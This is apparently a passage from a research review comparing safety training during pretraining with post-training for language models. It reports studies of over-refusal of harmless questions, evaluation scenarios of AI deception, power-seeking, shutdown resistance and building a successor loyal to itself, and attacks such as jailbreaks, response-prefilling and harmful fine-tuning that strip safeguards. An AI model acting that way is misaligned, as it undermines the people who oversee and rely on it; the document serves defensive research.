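If the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large as the alignment set, training on new data worsens the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer one further.

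The theorem assumes that the model fits all three datasets at once, whereas real training goes through them in order and the latest data often have the most influence. Under the theorem's weighted average, alignment training would barely change the model's behaviour. Suppose a kind of request is refused 10% of the time in the pretraining data and 90% of the time in the alignment data. With k = 1,000, the combined model would refuse it 10.08% of the time. Real fine-tuning changes behaviour far more than that, so the theorem is better read as an analogy than as a prediction of how fast alignment disappears.

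The experiments are more persuasive but also have gaps. To test *resistance*, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the earlier outputs may simply have been easier to predict.

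To test *rebound*, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. In one task the examples were positive and negative film reviews, and in the other, safe and unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The fall then slowed, which they interpret as the model nearing its pretraining distribution. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

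But unsafe examples would make a model less safe even without any elasticity. Fine-tuning on harmless data is a better test of a general drift, and Qi and colleagues' results are mixed. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 23.4%, but training on GSM8K raised it only to 3.3%. For Gemma, the same two tasks made almost no difference. The drift evidently depends on the model and the new data, not just on the sizes of the datasets. If the theory is broadly right, though, alignment should last longer when alignment data makes up more of the training data, which is one argument for including safety data in pretraining.

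### Adversarial fine-tuning in embedding space

Adversarial training has a direct counterpart in language models, but the attack is much harder to compute. Words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so the attack has to search over possible replacement words, which takes a great many model evaluations. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) avoids this search by perturbing the embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. Gradient descent can find the perturbed vectors quickly, though they may not correspond to any actual text.

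For a harmful request x, let y be a refusal and ŷ a harmful answer. The attack finds a perturbation δ, within a set limit for each token, that makes ŷ more likely. Their method CAT then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\right].$$

The first expectation makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under attack. The second trains the model on ordinary requests x_u and answers y_u, because the model may otherwise learn to refuse everything. A variant, CAPO, drops the ordinary data and uses a loss similar to DPO's to keep the model close to its original version.

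*Latent adversarial training* perturbs the network's hidden states instead. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits the model into a first part f and a second part g, adds a perturbation δ to the hidden states f(x), and trains the model so that g(f(x) + δ) gives the harmless answer.

Both approaches take little compute. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that CAT needs 1/299 as many forward and backward passes as R2D2, an earlier method that searches over words. They don't compare CAT with pretraining, but a rough estimate is possible for latent training. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a run of 500 steps, with 16 attack iterations and four weight updates per step. If each of the 20 passes per step covered 100,000 tokens, the run would process a billion tokens. TinyLlama's pretraining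 covered 3 trillion, about 3,000 times as many.

The gain in robustness is large for so short a run. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, tested several methods on 40 harmful requests, using direct requests and three kinds of attack. For Zephyr-7B, the average success rate fell from 85.6% to 7.5% with CAT. Their own addition, WARDEN, gives more weight to the examples on which the model does worst. It replaces the average adversarial loss with an expression of the form

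$$(\lambda+\kappa)\log\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{L}{\lambda+\kappa}\right)\right],$$

where L is the loss on one example. A small λ + κ concentrates training on the hardest examples, while a large one comes close to an ordinary average. The table shows average attack success with and without this change.

| Model | Base method | Without WARDEN | With WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% |
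| Zephyr-7B | MixAT (embedding and text attacks) | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 6.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 3.1% | 1.3% |

With only 40 requests, the smallest differences could be due to chance. A score of zero means only that these particular attacks failed.

CAT trains small LoRA adapters and keeps the original weights frozen. In image classifiers, adapters often gave poor robustness when the starting model wasn't robust. They may work better in CAT because chat models can already refuse, so training only has to make them refuse under more conditions. This would fit the superficial alignment hypothesis.

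Because refusals are easy to trigger, training can also make a model refuse harmless questions that it still knows how to answer. With CAT, Zephyr answered 90% of 40 simple, harmless questions, down from 100%. Its average usefulness score, which also includes knowledge and reasoning tests, fell less, from 79.9% to 76.3%. One version of WARDEN reduced attack success on Llama-3-8B to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of the harmless questions.

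Several newer methods try to reduce this loss of usefulness. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) adds a penalty on the embeddings and reports better usefulness at the same robustness, although the strength of the penalty made surprisingly little difference. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) notes that latent adversarial training needs large sets of harmless examples to preserve usefulness. Its method trains only on abstract statements about personality and uses no harmful requests or refusals. Eight training steps reduced attack success by 82% on average across six attacks, again suggesting that the model already had most of the behaviour that training brought out.

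Tests of excessive refusal are also becoming stricter. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) uses harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, where a model that refuses too readily is most likely to fail. Whether alignment survives further training has had less attention. The attacks in Zhang and colleagues' comparison all work through the prompt, so they don't show whether adversarial fine-tuning also makes alignment harder to train away.

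## Language models: safety during pretraining or only afterwards

Further fine-tuning can undo the safety behaviour that a language model learns in post-training, sometimes within a few weight updates. Several research groups have therefore tried to build safety into pretraining by removing dangerous text, rewriting it, labelling it or adding examples of good behaviour. In their experiments, these models usually did better than models aligned only after pretraining, especially under attack or after more fine-tuning. But starting early usually also meant using far more safety data. Adding a small amount of similar data just after pretraining worked nearly as well in the one experiment that tried it.

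### Marking good and bad text from the start

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues directly compared safety training during pretraining with safety training only afterwards. They trained small GPT-2 models (124 million parameters) on 3.32 billion tokens and tried to keep them from producing toxic language, personal information or badly formatted Python code. Despite the paper's title, automatic tools rather than people scored the text.

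The best method overall was *conditional training*. It splits each document into sentences or lines x¹, …, xⁿ and puts a marker cⁱ before each one, "good" if its score reaches a threshold and "bad" otherwise. The model then learns to predict the marked text in the usual way, by maximising

$$\log \pi_\theta(c^1,x^1,\ldots,c^n,x^n).$$

To generate text, the user starts the model with the "good" marker. The model has still learned from the bad text but rarely imitates it after this marker. In samples written without a prompt, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after standard pretraining. The model's general language abilities hardly changed, although it did worse on a test of writing working code. Deleting the worst documents also reduced unwanted text, but it harmed general abilities more than the markers did in two of the three tasks.

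Korbak and colleagues tested a later start by taking standard models 50% or 90% of the way through pretraining and using the scores only for the remaining tokens. Every model trained on the same total number of tokens. On personal information, the average score was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 when feedback began halfway and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. (The paper prints 3.3 billion tokens beside the last figure, apparently a slip for 330 million.) The model trained with feedback throughout was also more robust when another language model searched for prompts that would make it leak personal information. Its score took ten rounds of this search to reach the level that a fine-tuned model's score had reached after one.

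This comparison is stricter than most because it holds total tokens equal. But the model that started early trained on twice as much scored text as one late model and ten times as much as the other. The comparison between ΔCLIP and short fine-tuning has the same problem. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback. Their experiment doesn't show whether the same amount of feedback works better early. Testing that would require scoring only the first half of the data for one model and only the second half for another.

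The same tools scored both the training text and the final samples, so part of the improvement may be specific to those tools. The late models continued training on ordinary documents, whereas modern post-training uses conversations and preference pairs. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning.

### Pretraining text about AI systems

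Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI, including novels about murderous machines and research papers on deceptive models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text affects how a model behaves. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

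The test has 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, a model designing its successor can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. The researchers based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of these scenarios and withheld the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Pretraining text about AI | Questions used to write the documents | Withheld questions |
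|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had a large effect that carried over to questions the documents didn't cover. The evidence that negative stories make models misaligned is weaker. Each question had two options, so guessing would give 50%, and scores of 45% and 51% don't establish that a model has learned to prefer misaligned actions. The extra negative documents also made no difference on the withheld questions.

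All four models then went through identical post-training on 2.15 million conversations, followed by 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on text about aligned AI. Unexpectedly, the model pretrained on extra stories of misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to steer away from bad behaviour if it has already learned to recognise it.

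The lasting gap doesn't show that post-training is too weak to instil this behaviour. The test covers deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown, which only the pretraining documents dealt with. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic language and requests for dangerous help. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch complicates the comparison.

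They also tried adding the documents late, which gives better evidence about timing. In one version, the documents appeared only in *midtraining*, the last 9% of pretraining, when developers typically switch to higher-quality data. In another, an already finished base model trained on one billion more tokens, half of them synthetic documents about aligned AI. After post-training, this second model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout. (The 9% above comes from the run with the helpful system prompt, and these figures are probably from runs without it.)

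The late version used about a tenth as much synthetic text and did slightly less harm to general abilities, averaging 47% on seven benchmarks, against 45% for the early version and 49% for the ordinary model. Training a finished base model on such documents is a form of fine-tuning from baseline weights, and here it achieved nearly everything an early start did. The remaining two-point gap could be chance, because Tice and colleagues could train each model only once.

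Alignment pretraining did not prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misaligned more broadly. The main test is also just a choice between two described actions, and a model that picks the better one may still act differently over a long task in which nobody lists the options.

### Rewriting harmful text

Removing all harmful text to make pretraining safe can backfire. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents for risk from 0 (safe) to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data. They rewrote moderately risky text to explain the risks, and turned the most harmful text into dialogues in which one speaker politely refuses a request. They also rewrote those dialogues as educational articles about why the requests were wrong.

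The last intervention inserts a tag at random positions in harmful text, so that the model learns to predict the tag near such content. During decoding, a method called *SafeBeam* extends several candidate responses, discards the half with the highest probability that the tag comes next, and continues with the most likely of the remaining responses.

All the models had the same kind of post-training, including refusals, and afterwards almost no harmful requests succeeded against any of them. Differences appeared only after the researchers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of harmless maths problems. The table shows attack success after this fine-tuning.

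| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a risk score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten risky text | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |
| With tags as well (apparently using SafeBeam) | 8.4% |

The model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Maini and colleagues think it was trained on too little harmful content to learn how to respond to it. This fits the results of Korbak and colleagues, who kept the bad text in the training data and labelled it.

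They also tested when to introduce the tags. Attack success after the maths fine-tuning was about 30% when the tags appeared only in post-training and about 8% when they were in the pretraining data. This is a large difference for the same kind of intervention, but the model trained with tags from pretraining again saw far more tagged text.

These results cover only mild fine-tuning on harmless data. When other researchers fine-tuned the released model on harmful examples, it complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, and with more than 60% even with SafeBeam. The intervention seems to protect against accidental damage much better than against deliberate attempts to remove the safeguards.

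### Starting after a period of safe text

Maini and colleagues applied their interventions from the first token. Several of the same researchers then tested whether that was the best time to start. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and began the interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. Until then, the models trained only on text that had passed a safety filter. A fourth model trained only on filtered text throughout, so its "100%" start means it had no intervention beyond the filter.

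The best starting time depended on how the researchers generated responses. Ordinary sampling chose each token at random from the ten most likely, weighted by probability. The table gives the starting time with the lowest attack success for ordinary sampling and for SafeBeam.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
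| After fine-tuning on maths problems | About 20% | 0% |
| Automated search for a harmful prompt ending | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

For ordinary sampling after the maths fine-tuning, starting at 60% no longer worked best. The paper's text puts the best start at about 20%, while a figure caption gives 0% or 20%.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety better once it has a general grasp of language, but that SafeBeam needs a reliable link between the tag and harmful content, which takes longer to learn. Their measurements support the second idea, since an early start let a simple classifier separate safe from harmful text more accurately using the model's internal state, especially when the data included tags. There is no comparable evidence for the first idea.

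The start time also changed how much safety data each model saw. Interventions that started at 0% covered all 600 billion tokens of training, while those that started at 60% covered only the last 240 billion. More intervention data didn't consistently make the models safer, so quantity can't explain the whole pattern. But the reported variation comes from repeated sampling of responses, apparently not from repeated pretraining, so some of the differences could be peculiar to individual pretraining runs.

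An early start had small advantages elsewhere. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% with a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20% and 35.6% at 60%. Under ordinary sampling, models with earlier starts also answered harmless requests slightly more often.

These results count against the idea that safety training always works best when it starts at the first step. They don't show whether a developer can wait until ordinary, unfiltered pretraining is over, because even the models with late safety interventions began on filtered text.

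### Teaching the model to judge what it has just written

The tags in *Safety Pretraining* appear at random positions, so a tag may come before the harmful passage it is meant to mark. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a short safety label after every hundred words or so. A small classifier labels the preceding passage as safe or unsafe. If the passage is unsafe, the label also names the type of harm, and the text ends there. The model learns to predict these labels along with the rest of the text. In use, it labels its own response as it writes, and it should stop if it labels a passage unsafe.

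The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and used the same format of judgements in post-training. They trained a comparison model to make the judgements only in post-training, then measured how well each model recognised unsafe responses.

| Where the model learned to judge safety | Unsafe responses it caught (recall) | Flagged responses that were unsafe (precision) |
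|---|---|---|
| Post-training only | 80.35% | 97.75% |
| Pretraining and post-training | 91.22% | 94.89% |

Adding judgements to pretraining reduced the share of unsafe responses the model missed from 19.65% to 8.78%. False alarms became more common, but from a low level. The model with both stages was also less likely to stop making judgements when an attacker forced its response to begin with harmful words, an attack that exploits the shallowness of ordinary safety training.

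Both models kept their safety behaviour when later fine-tuned on harmless data. When fine-tuned on harmful data, the model with safety training only in post-training soon stopped making judgements, while the model with safety training in both pretraining and post-training kept making them for longer. After this harmful fine-tuning, the attack success rate for the model with both stages was 7%.

However, that result depends on two precautions that only the company hosting the model can enforce. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of the original safety examples into the attacker's data and changed the conversation format so that every response had to begin with a safety judgement. Without them, attack success rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Pretraining on safety judgements therefore gives little lasting protection once an attacker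 has the weights.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

A model that never learned a dangerous fact can't reveal it from memory, however an attacker changes its behaviour. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. They filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data, then evaluated the models on WMDP-Bio, a public test of related but relatively harmless knowledge.

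Their filter first flags documents that contain listed technical terms. In the weaker version, a language classifier then checks the flagged documents from the last part of pretraining and restores the harmless ones. The stronger version removes every flagged document, which were 8.42% of the documents in the main phase. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

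The effect lasted much longer than that of post-training methods, which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually undo. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on biothreat-related papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, and still found substantial resistance. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a post-training method that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text.

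The attacker's 305 million tokens are only about 1/1,800 of the pretraining data, and an attacker who can run 10,000 steps can run more. O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be obtaining good training data. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. This protection lasts only while the information is hard to find, because an attacker with suitable documents could teach the model what it lacks.

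Filtering also fails when the information is in the prompt. The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when given a paper's abstract that contained the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so the two methods can complement each other. But no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and documents in the prompt. Adding deliberately false documents about biology didn't help, and often raised the filtered models' test scores.

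### Why removing text helps in one case and hurts in another

Deleting pretraining text made models safer in O'Brien and colleagues' work but less safe in Maini and colleagues' work. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because filtering affects knowledge differently from *propensities*, which are tendencies such as being rude or agreeing to harmful requests. Detailed scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of what the model would need to learn them. A model can pick up a tendency to comply from ordinary helpful text, without precise knowledge. To learn when not to comply, it may need to see harmful requests and good responses to them.

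This is a hypothesis, but it fits the other results. In additional tests, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered versions of the Safety Pretraining model weren't consistently more resistant to fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. The hypothesis also fits the alignment pretraining results, where examples of good behaviour worked much better than removing text about AI.

Even knowledge is hard to remove completely if a model can infer it from what remains. Li and colleagues built an artificial world of compounds and health effects to test this. They treated statements that go from a drug to its effect, such as "drug B leads to heart failure", as harmless, since a patient might ask about side effects. They removed all statements in the opposite direction, which name a drug that someone could use to cause a given effect, because they counted these as harmful. They then trained a 135-million-parameter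 model on the rest.

The model learned to reverse the harmless facts. It gave harmful answers in 30.6% of attacks that supplied the beginning of a response, and in 43.2% of attacks after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every statement about a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero, but also lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.46% to 53.89%. Safety judgements worked better here, with attack success rates of 7.6% and 2.2% and 75% accuracy on safe questions.

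The filter in Deep Ignorance is closer to the broad version, since O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little. It reduced general ability far less than the broad version did, probably because biological threats are a small part of web text, whereas dangerous effects make up much of the artificial world. For a topic more closely tied to ordinary knowledge, such as chemistry or computer security, developers might have to choose between leaving enough to infer the dangerous part and removing much that is useful.

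### What developers have disclosed

By August 2025, several large developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had said publicly that they filtered harmful content from pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues, who cite these statements, report that none of the developers explained precisely what they removed, how much of it there was, how they found it or how they checked that the filtering worked. The statements also don't show how much filtering contributed to the safety of the finished models, or whether developers used the other interventions described here.

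### The case for post-training

The strongest practical argument for post-training is that repeating pretraining takes far more computation. Each pretraining run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, for a model far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The supervised part of their post-training processed about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number in pretraining. A developer with a finished base model can therefore try many versions of post-training with the computation needed for one new pretraining run. The argument is weaker for a developer who is about to pretrain a model anyway, because filtering or labelling the data adds little to the total computation.

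Post-training also makes it easier to correct a mistake in the *specification*, the description of what the model should and shouldn't do. Developers may find that they classified too much biology as dangerous, or that the model refuses questions it should answer. They can then change the post-training examples and repeat that stage. If the mistake shaped the pretraining data, a thorough correction may require another full pretraining run.

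None of the experiments addresses this problem. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing test to define unwanted knowledge and left open what developers should count as unwanted. As a partial remedy for models that run on the developer's own servers, they suggest giving trusted users access to the missing information through a database. That could restore facts, but it wouldn't correct a bad tendency learned in pretraining. Attackers can also remove alignment through the same elasticity that makes it easy for developers to revise.

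The small scale of the experiments is another reason for caution. The models had between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and their post-training was simple by commercial standards. Tice and colleagues, for example, used no reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. More extensive post-training might close some of the gaps. When Li and colleagues tested models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, the ability to recognise unsafe responses improved quickly with size even when the models learned it only in post-training. Models that learned it in both stages still did better at every size. Work on elasticity suggests the opposite trend, because larger models returned more readily to what they learned in pretraining. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether the benefit of early safety training would grow or shrink in a much larger model.

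The benefit also depends on who controls the model after release. In experiments by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, ordinary post-training already brought the success rate of direct harmful requests close to zero. A company that keeps the weights private can also monitor requests, restrict fine-tuning and repeat its safety training, but a developer who publishes the weights can do none of this for copies already downloaded. For that developer, the best-supported approach is to filter hazardous knowledge out of the pretraining data. The evidence for building in good behaviour during pretraining is weaker, because it has so far protected poorly against deliberate fine-tuning.
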